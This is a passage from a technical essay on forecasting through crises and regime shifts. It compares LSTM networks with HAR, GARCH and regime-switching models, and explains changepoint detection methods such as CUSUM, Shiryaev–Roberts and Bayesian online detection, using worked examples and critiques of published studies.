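| 4 | 92 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 5 | 94 | 92 | 2.1% |

The model predicts a return of zero every day, including the day of the crash, so on a chart its forecast looks like the price line shifted one day to the right. Its average error is still 3.0%, so a developer could call it 97% accurate.

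The illusion gets stronger over longer periods. If daily price changes are independent, with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the price level within a sample of $n$ days averages about $n\sigma^2/6$. The model's error variance is $\sigma^2$, so it leaves roughly $6/n$ of the variance unexplained. With 250 days that is 2.4%, or an $R^2$ of about 0.98.

If returns are unpredictable, today's price is the best forecast of tomorrow's, so an LSTM trained on squared error may learn to repeat it. A fair score therefore divides the model's error by the error of this no-change forecast, and a ratio of 1 means the model does no better than repeating today's price.

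Skill at predicting returns would be hard to detect in a crisis because crises are short. If a model explains a share $R^2$ of the variance of returns, the t-statistic for its improvement over a forecast of zero is about $\tfrac12\sqrt{nR^2}$, where $n$ is the number of trading days. A model that explains 1% of the variance needs 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, to reach a t-statistic of 2, the usual threshold for significance. In a 60-day crisis, a model would have to explain about a quarter of the variance to reach it.

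### The HAR model and its regimes

Volatility offers a better test because forecasters can measure it each day from prices within the day. If $r_s$ is the return over each five-minute interval, the day's realized volatility in percent is

$$y_t = 100\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_s r_s^2}$$

The standard benchmark is the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009. It uses the latest day's volatility and its averages over the last week and month (5 and 22 trading days):

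$$\hat y_{t+1}=\alpha+\beta_1 y_t+\beta_5\,\bar y_{t,5}+\beta_{22}\,\bar y_{t,22}$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.05$ and the daily, weekly and monthly coefficients are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. After a month of 1% volatility, the forecast is 1%. If volatility then jumps to 5% for a day, the weekly average rises to 1.8% and the monthly average to 1.18%. The next forecast is $0.05+2.00+0.54+0.30=2.9$%.

HAR adapts well to a lasting shift because its coefficients add up to nearly 1. Here the sum is 0.95, so by the earlier formula for linear forecasters, the eventual bias is 5% of the shift. If volatility moves from 1% to 3% and stays there, the forecast ends up 0.1 percentage points too low. This holds even if the training data contain no crisis, and HAR's forecasts have no upper limit.

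Three extensions let $\alpha$ and $\beta_1$ depend on the state of the market. Threshold HAR switches them when an observed variable, such as the latest change in volatility, crosses a set value. Smooth-transition HAR blends the two sets of coefficients gradually. Markov-switching HAR treats the state as hidden, estimates the probability of each state from the data and uses those probabilities to weight the states' forecasts. In the example, suppose the turbulent state has an intercept of 0.6 and a daily coefficient of 0.6. Its forecast is 4.4, and if the estimated probability of that state is 80%, the combined forecast is 4.1.

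### Two crises at the Federal Reserve

*Linear and Nonlinear Econometric Models versus Machine-Learning Models* (Kilic, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, compares ten models on S&P 500 data from 1996 to November 2025. The forecasts begin in 2006, and Kilic retrains the models every January on either the whole history or the last ten years.

The networks include an LSTM without attention, an LSTM and a GRU with attention (a learned weighting of past states), and a feedforward network. In the basic comparison, all of them receive HAR's three averages. The feedforward network uses only the latest values, while the gated networks use a sequence of 5, 22 or 66 days. The table gives the mean squared error of one-day forecasts after training on the last ten years.

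| Episode | HAR | Markov-switching HAR | Feedforward | LSTM | GRU with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, Dec 2007 – Jun 2009 | 0.315 | 0.139 | 0.318 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| European debt crisis, Jan 2010 – Jun 2013 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| Pandemic, Feb – Apr 2020 | 0.865 | 0.343 | 0.846 | 1.475 | 1.237 |
| Inflation and rate rises, Jun 2021 – Dec 2024 | 0.059 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

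The LSTM's squared error was 40% higher than HAR's in the financial crisis and 71% higher in the pandemic. In the two milder episodes, the LSTM matched HAR once and was 10% better the other time. The gaps in absolute error were smaller, at 14% in the financial crisis and 22% in the pandemic. Squaring explains much of the difference between the two measures, but not quite all of it, so a few very large misses probably contributed.

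An earlier version of the paper, *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* (Kilic, 2025), lists errors for each year from 2006 to 2023. In the 16 years other than 2008 and 2020, the mean squared error averages 0.042 for each of HAR, the LSTM and the GRU. In 2008 it was 0.313 for HAR, 0.492 for the LSTM and 0.541 for the GRU. Nearly all of the networks' disadvantage therefore comes from the two crisis years, and almost all of the GRU's comes from 2008.

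The feedforward network kept up with HAR in both crises of the 2026 study. Its hidden units are bounded too, so a ceiling on the output can't fully explain the LSTM's errors. The two networks differ in how they handle past values. The index's daily volatility peaked at 11%, about 15 standard deviations above the mean. A feedforward unit can swing from one extreme to the other in a day, but an LSTM adds less than 1 to its cell state per step, so it may need several days to respond fully to such a jump. Kilic suggests instead that the gated networks keep old information for too long. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

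Narrow training data may also have played a part. For 2020, a model trained on the previous ten years used data from 2010 to 2019, which leave out the financial crisis. Kilic also ran the models with added predictors, including news sentiment, a measure of financial stress and the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. The next table compares the mean squared errors over all test years.

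| Training data | LSTM, volatility only | HAR, volatility only | LSTM, added predictors | HAR, added predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last ten years | 0.109 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Whole history | 0.103 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |

The LSTM caught up with HAR only when it had both the longer history and the added predictors. The longer history alone did not change the broad ranking in the crises. With both, the LSTM was also narrowly the best of all ten models at one-day forecasts during the pandemic. One episode can't prove much, but this result is consistent with the training and broad-data views, since the network had been trained on one earlier crisis and had inputs that could signal another.

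Infrequent refitting and too few random starts also don't explain the networks' poor results well. Refitting the models every quarter instead of every year barely changed the ranking. In a check on the index from 2020 to 2025, averaging each network over 40 random starts instead of 3 also made little difference to the ranking.

### What changed between the two versions

Markov-switching HAR performs best in the 2026 table by a wide margin. In the July 2025 version, the same kind of model did not beat plain HAR in any of the 18 test years. In the August 2026 version, its squared error over the full period was 45% below HAR's, and it had the lowest error in 18 or 19 of 20 years. Smooth-transition HAR, which performed best in 2025, now performs about as well as HAR. ARFIMA, a linear model in which the effect of a shock fades very slowly, had the highest one-day error in 2025 but now has the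 lowest error at 22 days, a horizon the new version added.

The later version changed the data source, extended the sample by almost two years, and added an adjustment for overnight price moves. It also used simpler networks, with one recurrent layer instead of up to five. None of these changes obviously explains why one regression model went from worse than HAR to far better.

Some of the figures look wrong. In the 2025 version, smooth-transition HAR has a mean squared error of 0.045 over the full period, but its yearly errors average 0.064, the same as HAR's. Its first place overall may therefore be a mistake in the table. In the 2026 version, ARFIMA's error is 0.104 at one, five and 22 days, while every other model's error more than doubles over that range. Volatility should be harder to predict a month ahead than a day ahead. One would expect a constant error if the 22-day forecasts had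 used data up to the day before the outcome.

The Markov-switching result also needs checking. In that model, the hidden state on a given day governs the next day's outcome. If the estimate of the state used that outcome, the forecast would look much too good. Kilic states that the probabilities use only data available at the time, which rules out this error if the code does the same. But the model also had the lowest one-day error on at least 39 of 40 individual shares, and such a large and uniform gain is surprising when the other nine models have much the same information.

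The 2026 study has not been replicated, so it is weak evidence that regime-switching models beat gated networks in a crisis. The evidence that plain HAR beats them is stronger, because HAR had the lower error in the financial crisis in both versions, even though the versions used different data sources and network designs.

### Why other studies favour machine learning

Christensen and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about machine learning. They forecast volatility for the companies in the Dow Jones index, and their methods beat HAR and its variants even with the same three averages as inputs. They tested penalised regressions, decision trees and feedforward networks, but no gated networks. Their result is therefore compatible with the Federal Reserve study, in which the feedforward network also did well.

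The amount of training data also differs. In one of their illustrations, they fit the models to 3,388 days of Apple data. For individual shares, Kilic trained on about 1,250 days at a time and tested from 2020 to 2025. In those tests, the LSTM's median squared error one day ahead was 35% higher than HAR's, and the feedforward network's was 8% higher.

The comparison also depends on the forecast horizon. Christensen and colleagues found larger gains at longer horizons, which they attribute to slower-changing forecasts that capture the long memory of volatility. In Kilic's 40 shares, the LSTM's disadvantage shrank from 35% at one day to 4% at 22 days. During the pandemic, its error on the index exceeded HAR's by 71% at one day, 31% at five and 14% at 22. A slow response is the greatest disadvantage in one-day forecasts, because HAR also predicts jumps poorly a month ahead.

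Two other studies in Kilic's literature review did use LSTMs and reported that they beat simpler models. Bucci (2020) forecast the monthly volatility of the S&P 500, and recurrent networks, including an LSTM, beat the econometric models. However, monthly data smooths out a crash of a few days, and even a long crisis provides only a dozen or so observations. Rahimikia and Poon studied 23 Nasdaq shares with a very large set of inputs from order books and news. Their LSTM beat HAR, especially when volatility was not extreme, which fits the pattern of networks doing best in ordinary conditions.

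Chagas and colleagues' LSTM did well on the most volatile outcomes, which is harder to reconcile with the pattern, though its five-day horizon may have helped. The LSTM's poor results in the European gas crisis fit the pattern better.

### Losses in the tail

Banks that hold capital against bad days usually rely on value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed on, say, 5% or 1% of days. A common way to estimate it is GARCH, a family of models in which yesterday's return updates the variance:

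$$\sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha X_{t-1}^2+\beta\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

Here $X_{t-1}$ is the last return. *Estimating value at risk* (Ormaniec, Pitera and colleagues, 2022) fitted this equation to the Nasdaq-100 share index and got $\omega=0.000004$, $\alpha=0.17$ and $\beta=0.8$. With these values, typical daily volatility is 1.15%, and the 5% value-at-risk is 1.9% if the noise is normal. After a one-day fall of 7%, the volatility estimate jumps to 3.1% and the value-at-risk to 5.1%. The extra variance then halves about every 23 trading days. GARCH doesn't predict the fall, but its risk estimate rises by the next morning, even if the data used to fit it contain no earlier crash.

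Ormaniec and colleagues compared GARCH with a tiny LSTM, which has five recurrent units followed by a layer of 16 units whose outputs have no upper bound. They trained the LSTM on the quantile score, which at the 5% level penalizes each point by which a loss exceeds the estimate 19 times as heavily as each point by which the estimate exceeds the loss. On simulated data from GARCH processes, the LSTM did about as well as GARCH. On real market data, it responded more strongly than GARCH to rising and falling volatility, and it had the best quantile score and the most accurate rate of exceptions (days when the loss exceeded the estimate).

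So a gated network performed better here, but the test was short. It covers about 500 days, on which a perfect model would have five exceptions at the 1% level, give or take two by chance. Its averages also mix calm and turbulent days. If a model responds strongly to volatility, its estimate can jump after a crash and tie up capital long after the higher estimate is useful. The exception rate doesn't penalise this, and the quantile score penalises it only lightly.

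Kilic's test of value-at-risk is ten times as long, with 4,960 days, and uses each model's volatility forecast to scale past returns. When the models were trained on the whole history, losses exceeded the 1% level on 1.28% of days for HAR, 1.23% for the LSTM and 1.27% for the GRU with attention, or about 60 days each. When they were trained on the last ten years, HAR did better than both gated networks on a stricter score that also counts how large the worst losses are. The differences in that score were much less clear within the two big crises.

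### A portfolio that lost its lead after the crash

Some developers skip the forecast and train a network to choose the portfolio. Luo and Skufca (2026), in *Enhancing Portfolio Optimization with Deep Learning Insights*, repeated an Oxford study of this kind. Their LSTM reads 50 days of prices and returns for four assets (funds of US shares, bonds and commodities, plus the VIX) and sets each day's portfolio weights. It is trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. They compare it with a standard method, mean-variance optimisation, which sets the weights from the average returns, variances and correlations of the past three years.

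The LSTM was ahead of the standard method on 72% of days from 2011 to April 2020, but on 48% from May 2020 to December 2023. These percentages seem to compare Sharpe ratios over the preceding year, because the LSTM also led an equally weighted portfolio on 90% of days, which would be almost impossible with daily returns. In the later period, the ratio averaged 1.29 for the LSTM and 1.26 for the standard method, a difference that chance could easily explain.

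The LSTM's lead disappeared after the crash of March 2020, which falls in the first period and during which the original study had reported a strong performance. A change of regime in the years of inflation and rising interest rates could explain the loss, but nobody tested this. Each day's ratio is based on a year of data, and neighbouring days share almost all of that year, so the second period amounts to fewer than four independent years.

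Including the VIX also inflates the LSTM's results in a crash. The VIX tends to soar when shares fall, and the LSTM at times put up to a quarter of the portfolio into it. But the VIX is an index that investors can't hold. They can only buy contracts linked to it, which behave differently and often lose money in quiet times. When Luo and Skufca replaced the four assets with a share index, corporate bonds, gold and cash, the LSTM's Sharpe ratio was 0.81, compared with 1.08 for the standard method and 0.89 for equal weights. Its largest loss from a peak was 20%, compared with 6% for the standard method.

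### How little two crises can prove

In the 2025 version of the Federal Reserve study, a score that penalises underpredicted volatility more heavily was 0.109 for the LSTM and 0.051 for HAR over 18 years. The LSTM's score is more than double HAR's, but the difference is not statistically significant. About 64% of the LSTM's total comes from 2008, so the comparison depends on a few months. Kilic also used a procedure that discards models significantly worse than the best one, and it discarded none in 2008 or 2020, the years most relevant here.

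In a direct comparison of squared errors, HAR was significantly better than the LSTM and the GRU in 2008, but not in 2020. A test on the 250 or so days of one year can only show that these networks did worse in that crisis. Two crises are too few to show whether gated networks tend to do worse in crises generally.

If the LSTM and HAR each had a 50% chance of forecasting better in any crisis, HAR would still win two out of two a quarter of the time and five out of five 3% of the time. If HAR's chance were 70%, researchers would need nearly 40 independent crises for an 80% chance of detecting its advantage.

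Testing more shares from the same crisis adds little information. If the errors on 40 shares have a correlation of 0.8 in March 2020, the formula from the Uber example shows that they carry about as much information as 1.2 independent shares.

A convincing test would therefore include crises from many countries and several decades. Five-minute prices don't go back far enough, but daily high and low prices go back much further and give a rougher measure of volatility. Researchers should mark the start of each crisis with a fixed rule that uses only information available at the time. That would keep false alarms in the sample and prevent researchers from choosing episodes after seeing the forecasts.

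A test would need at least four forecasts of each crisis from the same inputs: HAR, a feedforward network, an LSTM trained on data with earlier crises, and an identical LSTM trained on the same amount of data without them. If only the last failed, the cause would be the lack of earlier crises in its training data. If both LSTMs failed and the feedforward network did not, the cause would be how gated networks handle a sudden jump. Each crisis should count as one result, even if it hits many countries in the same weeks, as in 2008 and 2020.

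## Can a model tell a passing shock from a new regime in time?

In the HAR example, volatility jumped from 1% to 5% in a day and the next forecast was 2.9%. If the jump was a one-day panic and volatility returns to 1%, that forecast is 1.9 points too high. If a crisis has begun and volatility stays at 5%, it is 2.1 points too low. A forecaster who ignores the jump is right only in the first case, and one who repeats the latest value is right only in the second. Each is off by 4 points in the other case.

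If a share $p$ of such jumps last, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is $1+4p$, so HAR's 2.9% minimizes that error when just under half of them last. It still misses by about 2 percentage points each time. Chen and Liu showed that the latest residual fits an impulse and a level shift equally well, so nothing in the jump itself can improve the forecast. The forecaster has to wait for more observations or look for a clue in other data. Changepoint detection raises an alarm when recent data no longer fit the old regime, and it has a well-developed theory of how long that wait must be.

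### The CUSUM procedure

The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed for factory inspection in 1954. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give it as

$$W_n=\max\!\Big(0,\;W_{n-1}+\log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\Big),\qquad W_0=0$$

where $f_0$ is the probability density of an observation under the old regime and $f_1$ its density under the new one. The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. In the old regime the logarithm is negative on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change it is positive on average, and the sum climbs.

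For normal data and an upward shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, the logarithm equals $\delta x-\delta^2/2$. In the table, $x$ is a forecaster's error in standard deviations and $\delta=2$, so each error adds $2x-2$. The threshold is 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 steps between false alarms.

| Step | Error, lasting shift | Sum | Error, impulse | Sum |
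|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The two series are the same up to step 4, when the disturbance begins. The lasting shift triggers an alarm at step 6, but the impulse never triggers one.

A larger impulse would have caused a false alarm. An error of 5 adds 8 to the sum, which alone exceeds the threshold. CUSUM compares only two possibilities, the old regime and a lasting shift, and an error of 5 fits the shift better, though it fits both poorly. Engineers can prevent this false alarm by capping how much one observation can add. With a cap of 4, a sum that starts at zero needs at least two large errors to trigger an alarm, but the cap also delays the alarm for some real shifts.

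The choice of $\delta$ also affects the delay. If the true shift is only one standard deviation, each error adds $2\times1-2=0$ on average, so the sum has no upward trend and the alarm may take a very long time. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, cite experiments in which designing the detector for the wrong change lengthened the delay by hundreds of percent.

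Those experiments used the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a close relative of CUSUM. CUSUM in effect picks the most likely starting date for the change, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible date:

$$R_n=(1+R_{n-1})\,\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)},\qquad R_0=0$$

On the shifted series above, $R_n$ is 139 at step 4, 464 at step 5 and about 7,600 at step 6, so with a threshold of 1,000 the alarm again comes at step 6. Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest possible average delay when a monitor runs for a long time and restarts after each false alarm.

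### How fast any detector can be

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit that no detector can beat when false alarms are rare:

$$\text{delay}\;\approx\;\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average number of steps between false alarms, and $D$ is the average of $\log(f_1/f_0)$ over observations from the new regime. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to text from language models, explains that keeping false alarms that rare requires $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence, and that each new observation supplies $D$ units on average. For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in normally distributed data, $D=\delta^2/2$. The table assumes one false alarm per 1,000 steps.

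| Shift, in standard deviations | Evidence per step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,380 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, explains that no detector is fastest for every possible date of the change. Lorden judged detectors by their worst-case delay, and by that standard CUSUM is exactly optimal. A less pessimistic measure of delay leads to the same limit, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026).

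Making false alarms much rarer adds little detection delay. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee with a shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times less likely raised the average delay from 13.9 to 18.6 steps. The size of the shift matters far more, because halving it quadruples the delay.

However, the total squared error that a shift adds before the alarm hardly depends on the shift's size. If the shift biases each forecast by $b$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, each step before the alarm adds $b^2$ to the squared error, and the alarm takes about $2\sigma^2\ln\gamma/b^2$ steps. The total is therefore about $2\sigma^2\ln\gamma$, or $14\sigma^2$, for any $b$ small enough that the delay is longer than one step.

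Detection depends on the shift in the forecast errors, which can be much smaller than the shift in the series. In the earlier example with a carry-over of 0.8, the mean moved by 10 but the bias was only 2. If $\sigma=2$, that is a shift of one standard deviation, and by the time the alarm comes, 14 steps later, the series has completed 96% of its move. This is somewhat less of a problem for users of Hendry's differencing. Differencing helps only when the bias exceeds $\sigma$, so the limit is 14 steps or less for every shift that justifies using it.

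Volatility changes also leave evidence at each step. If the standard deviation is multiplied by $r$, then $D=(r^2-1)/2-\ln r$. For the Sri Lankan share index, the resulting delay is about 4 trading days for the rise in volatility at the start of the pandemic, 27 days for the further rise around the default, and 15 days for the fall afterwards. These delays are optimistic because they are based on normal, independent returns and a detector that knows both volatilities in advance. Large returns are more common in real data than in a normal distribution, and each one looks like evidence of higher volatility.

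### A crash that everyone saw and a turn that nobody could

Pepelyshev and Polunchenko studied the share price of Host Hotels, an American hotel owner, from 2000 to March 2007. In September 2001 the price fell from about $13 to about $7, after the attacks on the World Trade Center destroyed one of the company's hotels and damaged another. The fall appears as one enormous spike in the daily price changes. In March 2003 the price began a rise that lasted for years, but the date doesn't stand out in a chart of the daily changes, because the average change only went from −0.3 cents to 2.0 cents a day, against a standard deviation of 23 cents.

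That is a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, the limit is almost 1,400 trading days, longer than the four years of data that followed. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko report that CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both performed well on this series, with Shiryaev–Roberts slightly ahead. But they had already dated the turn and estimated the averages on either side of it from the whole record, which an investor in 2003 couldn't have done.

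Whether the crash counts as a passing shock or a new regime also depends on the series. It is an impulse in the daily changes but a step in the price, so a model trained on prices would have had to adjust to the new level.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM produces an alarm or nothing. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead compute a probability for every possible run length $r_t$, the number of steps since the last change. When a new value $x_t$ arrives, each run length either grows by one or drops to zero:

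$$P(r_t=r_{t-1}+1,\,x_{1:t})=P(r_{t-1},\,x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t\;(1-H)$$
$$P(r_t=0,\,x_{1:t})=\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(r_{t-1},\,x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t\;H$$

The factor $\pi_t$ is the probability density of $x_t$ given only the data from that run, and $H$ is the chance of a change at any step. Dividing by the total gives the probability of each run length. The next forecast is an average over all run lengths, weighted by these probabilities, so it moves gradually from the old level to the new one as evidence accumulates.

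Suppose a series has stayed near 0 for a long time with noise of standard deviation 1. The level changes once every 250 steps on average, and new levels scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. If the next value is 3, the probability that the level has changed is only 6%. A second 3 raises it to 80% and a third to more than 99%. If the second value is 0 instead, the probability drops below 1%.

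A single value of 6, however, raises the probability of a change above 99.9%. Like CUSUM, the basic algorithm has no category for an impulse. When the series returns to 0, the algorithm assigns the highest probability to a second change and estimates the old level from scratch, because it treats successive regimes as unrelated.

Adding the missing category, outliers, helps a great deal, and *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) presents one version that does so. Suppose that in the earlier example outliers are ten times as common as changes and scatter just as widely. After a single 6, the probability of a lasting change is still 1 in 11, as assumed beforehand, because the value fits both explanations equally well. A second 6 raises the probability to about 95%. One extra observation makes this much difference only because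 these outliers last one step and are independent. If a sensor fault can last a week, the forecaster has to wait more than a week to tell it from a lasting change.

The user also has to choose $H$. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats it only as a sensitivity setting. Adams and MacKay set it to 1 in 250 for daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, a period that included the Arab oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. They plot the run-length probabilities with these events marked but don't measure delays or count false alarms, so the example shows how the method works but provides little evidence of its reliability.

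### Discounting suspicious observations

A recurrent network can use these ideas by giving surprising values less influence. In *Recurrent Neural Networks and Robust Time Series Prediction*, Connor, Martin and Atlas (1994) passed the data through a filter that pulls outliers towards the forecast, then trained the network on the result. On electricity demand, the filter removed holidays, and networks trained on the filtered series predicted better. But such a network learns nothing about holidays, which are the cases Uber wanted to forecast.

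The same filter can also clean a trained model's inputs to keep a faulty reading from lingering in its memory. For example, a forecaster might repeat the latest value, with a filter that lets each value differ from its forecast by at most 2. The table shows the errors when the series jumps by 10.

| Case | Errors without the filter | Errors with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting shift | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 |
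| Impulse | 10, −10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, −2, 0, 0, 0 |

The filter lowers squared error by 96 when the jump is an impulse and raises it by 120 when the jump is a shift, so it reduces total error if impulses are more than 1.25 times as common as shifts of that size. A stricter filter that threw out every value more than 4 away from its forecast would handle the impulse perfectly but never recover from the shift, because it would reject each new value as another outlier. An LSTM whose input gate closes on unusual values could fail in the same way.

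Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Online Time Series Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this problem in a network that keeps learning from new data. Their method weights each update by how well the new observation fits the recent distribution of the series, so an isolated anomaly changes the network little. If the new values persist until they dominate the recent data, their updates gain weight and the network adapts. It still adapts with a delay, which depends on how much recent data the method uses for comparison.

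### Giving the network a changepoint score

The alternative is to leave the data unchanged and give the network an extra input that measures how likely it is that a change has recently occurred. Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2021) did this in *Slow Momentum with Fast Reversion* for an LSTM that trades futures. Trend-following strategies lose money when a trend reverses, and the researchers wanted the network to learn from examples how to respond.

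Each day, their detector fits two models to the most recent returns. Both are Gaussian processes, flexible curves whose parameters describe how widely and how smoothly the returns vary. In one model the parameters stay the same throughout, and in the other they change at one date. If allowing the change improves the log-likelihood by $g$, the score is

$$\nu=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A score of 0.5 means no improvement. For the US S&P 500 index in the first quarter of 2020, $g$ was about 40 and the score was almost exactly 1. The LSTM receives the score and the estimated date of the change, along with returns over several periods, and sets a position between −1 and 1 in each of 50 futures contracts. Wood and colleagues trained it to maximise the Sharpe ratio, retrained it every five years and tested it on data from 1995 to 2020.

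| Days of returns used by the detector | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| No detector | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.77 |
| 21 | 2.04 |
| 63 | 2.08 |
| 126 | 1.75 |
| 252 | 1.45 |
| Chosen anew for each test period | 2.16 |

The best version improved the ratio by a third. In the more turbulent years 2015–2020, the 21-day detector improved it by about 70% on average over five repeated runs. When given a full year of returns, the detector made the LSTM worse. Wood and colleagues think it then gave too much weight to large changes far in the past. Supplying scores from several window lengths at once also made the results worse.

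Nearly all of the gain came from lower risk. The average annual return rose only from 3.53% to 3.64%, while its volatility fell from 2.52% to 1.73%. This is consistent with the detector's score, which reacts to changes in how returns vary but doesn't indicate which way prices will go. The LSTM may have learned to take smaller positions in unsettled markets. It might have learned the same thing from a measure of recent volatility, but the comparison didn't include an LSTM with that input.

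The main results also leave out trading costs, which could matter a lot because the strategy earns part of its profit by switching positions and quickly switching back. The score is good evidence that an LSTM can use a changepoint signal, but weaker evidence that it can tell a passing shock from a lasting one.

### Several networks for several regimes

If regimes come back, a model can keep a separate network for each and only has to work out which one applies. In *A Regime-Switching Recurrent Neural Network Model Applied to Wind Time Series*, Nikolaev, Smirnov and colleagues combine two small ungated recurrent networks. They weight each regime's forecast by the probability of that regime, as in Markov-switching HAR.

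For example, suppose one network forecasts a wind speed of 12 metres per second for windy weather and the other forecasts 6 for calm weather, both with a standard deviation of 2. Each regime has a 95% chance of continuing at every step, and there is currently a 95% probability that the regime is calm.

- Allowing for a switch, the chance that the next step is windy is $0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.95=0.095$. The combined forecast is 6.6.
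- The wind turns out to be 12. This is 90 times as likely in the windy regime as in the calm one, which raises the probability of the windy regime to 90%.
- Allowing again for a switch, that becomes 86%. If the two networks' forecasts stay the same, the next combined forecast is 11.2.

The model has almost fully adjusted after one observation because the regimes are three standard deviations apart and it already has a network for each. But a single gust would move the forecast just as far, and the model would have no network for a third kind of weather.

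Nikolaev and colleagues tested their model on midday wind speeds at a station in Iceland, training on data from 2000 and forecasting 2001. It was 4% more accurate than a single recurrent network and 13% more accurate than a switching model built from linear regressions. But this is weak evidence that switching helps. They retrained all the models after every forecast, which gives even a single network a chance to adapt. The two networks' average outputs were also very close, so they can't have represented sharply different levels of wind. The reported errors are averages over the year, and there is no separate figure for the days around a switch.

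Fixed switching probabilities are a further weakness. If a regime has a 95% chance of continuing each day, one that has lasted two days is as likely to end the next day as one that has lasted two hundred. Tajeuna, Bouguessa and Wang (2021), in *Modeling Regime Shifts in Multiple Time Series*, argue that a single table of probabilities cannot capture how the chance of a switch changes over time, and they model it with survival analysis, the statistics of lifetimes. This could help separate shocks from new regimes if each has a typical duration, but a forecaster would need records of many past regimes to estimate those durations.

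### Alarms from the weather before the rain

So far the detector has watched the series itself, so it could respond only after the disturbance began. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Small-Area Precipitation Forecasting and Drought-Flood Early Warning*, watch the hidden state of a recurrent network that forecasts rain from rainfall, temperature, humidity and the rotation of the air. During training, a penalty pushes the network towards states $h_t$ that a second small network $g$ can reconstruct from the next state. The reconstruction error

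$$r_t=\lVert h_t-g(h_{t+1})\rVert$$

should then stay small in familiar weather and grow when an unfamiliar pattern sets in. It feeds a Shiryaev–Roberts detector, whose threshold Foo and Chang set by simulation on ordinary years to give one false alarm per 500 days for droughts, or per 1,000 hours for floods in Taiwan.

The table compares it with the best existing rule in each place, which is CUSUM on a three-month rainfall index for droughts and Taiwan's official heavy-rain alert for floods. The table shows false alarms as a share of all alarms.

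| Event and place | Detected, existing rule | Detected, new method | False alarms, existing rule | False alarms, new method | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought, Taiwan | 80% | 88% | 20% | 7% | 9 days |
| Drought, Horn of Africa | 76% | 84% | 24% | 9% | 12 days |
| Drought, Texas | 78% | 87% | 22% | 8% | 8 days |
| Flood, Tamsui basin | 89% | 92% | 23% | 7% | 4.2 hours |
| Flood, Zhuoshui basin | 87% | 90% | 26% | 8% | 3.1 hours |

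Without the penalty, false alarms in the Tamsui basin rose to 31%, so an ordinary network's hidden state would not have worked. In September 2023, as Typhoon Haikui approached, the alarm came 4 hours before the official alert and 6.5 hours before the heaviest rain.

These results warrant caution. The drought rule could hardly have given early warning, because the researchers dated each drought by the same rainfall index. Its false-alarm share also equals its share of missed droughts in all three places, which is possible only if it raised exactly as many alarms as there were droughts. For floods, one false alarm per 1,000 hours would mean about 88 in the ten years to 2022, but Foo and Chang count 2. They may have counted only alarms during storms, in which case the figure doesn't show how often the system would disturb its users.

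The typhoon warning could not have been issued in real time with the inputs the paper used. More than half of the signal came from the air's rotation, which was taken from a reconstruction of past weather. The paper acknowledges that such data arrive four to five days late, which rules out using them for flood warnings. A simple rainfall threshold also gave a warning 80 minutes before the official alert that night, although the paper's table lists the threshold's warning as later. The network's hourly rain forecasts were no better than a plain GRU's and worse than the seasonal average.

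The idea is still promising for events with precursors. The delay limit applies to the signal a detector monitors, so if the air changes hours before the rain, a detector that monitors the air can register that change late and still give people downstream early warning.

### Where an alarm can help

An alarm is useful when the new regime outlasts the delay in detecting it. The volatility regime around Sri Lanka's default lasted 200 trading days, so even an alarm 27 days late would still have come with most of it remaining. A three-day panic with the same volatility would have ended long before the alarm. After a lasting location shift, an alarm can end a forecast bias that would otherwise continue indefinitely. After a change in volatility, it doesn't improve the point forecast, but it gives a bank reason to widen its intervals or hold more capital.

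Gradual changes are easier to detect than their small increments suggest. If the level drifts by 0.1 standard deviations per step, the evidence grows with the cube of time, and a detector set to the pace of the drift reaches the threshold after about 16 steps, compared with 1,380 for a single shift of 0.1 standard deviations. But after 16 steps the level has drifted by 1.6 standard deviations, so the forecasts have already been wrong for some time.

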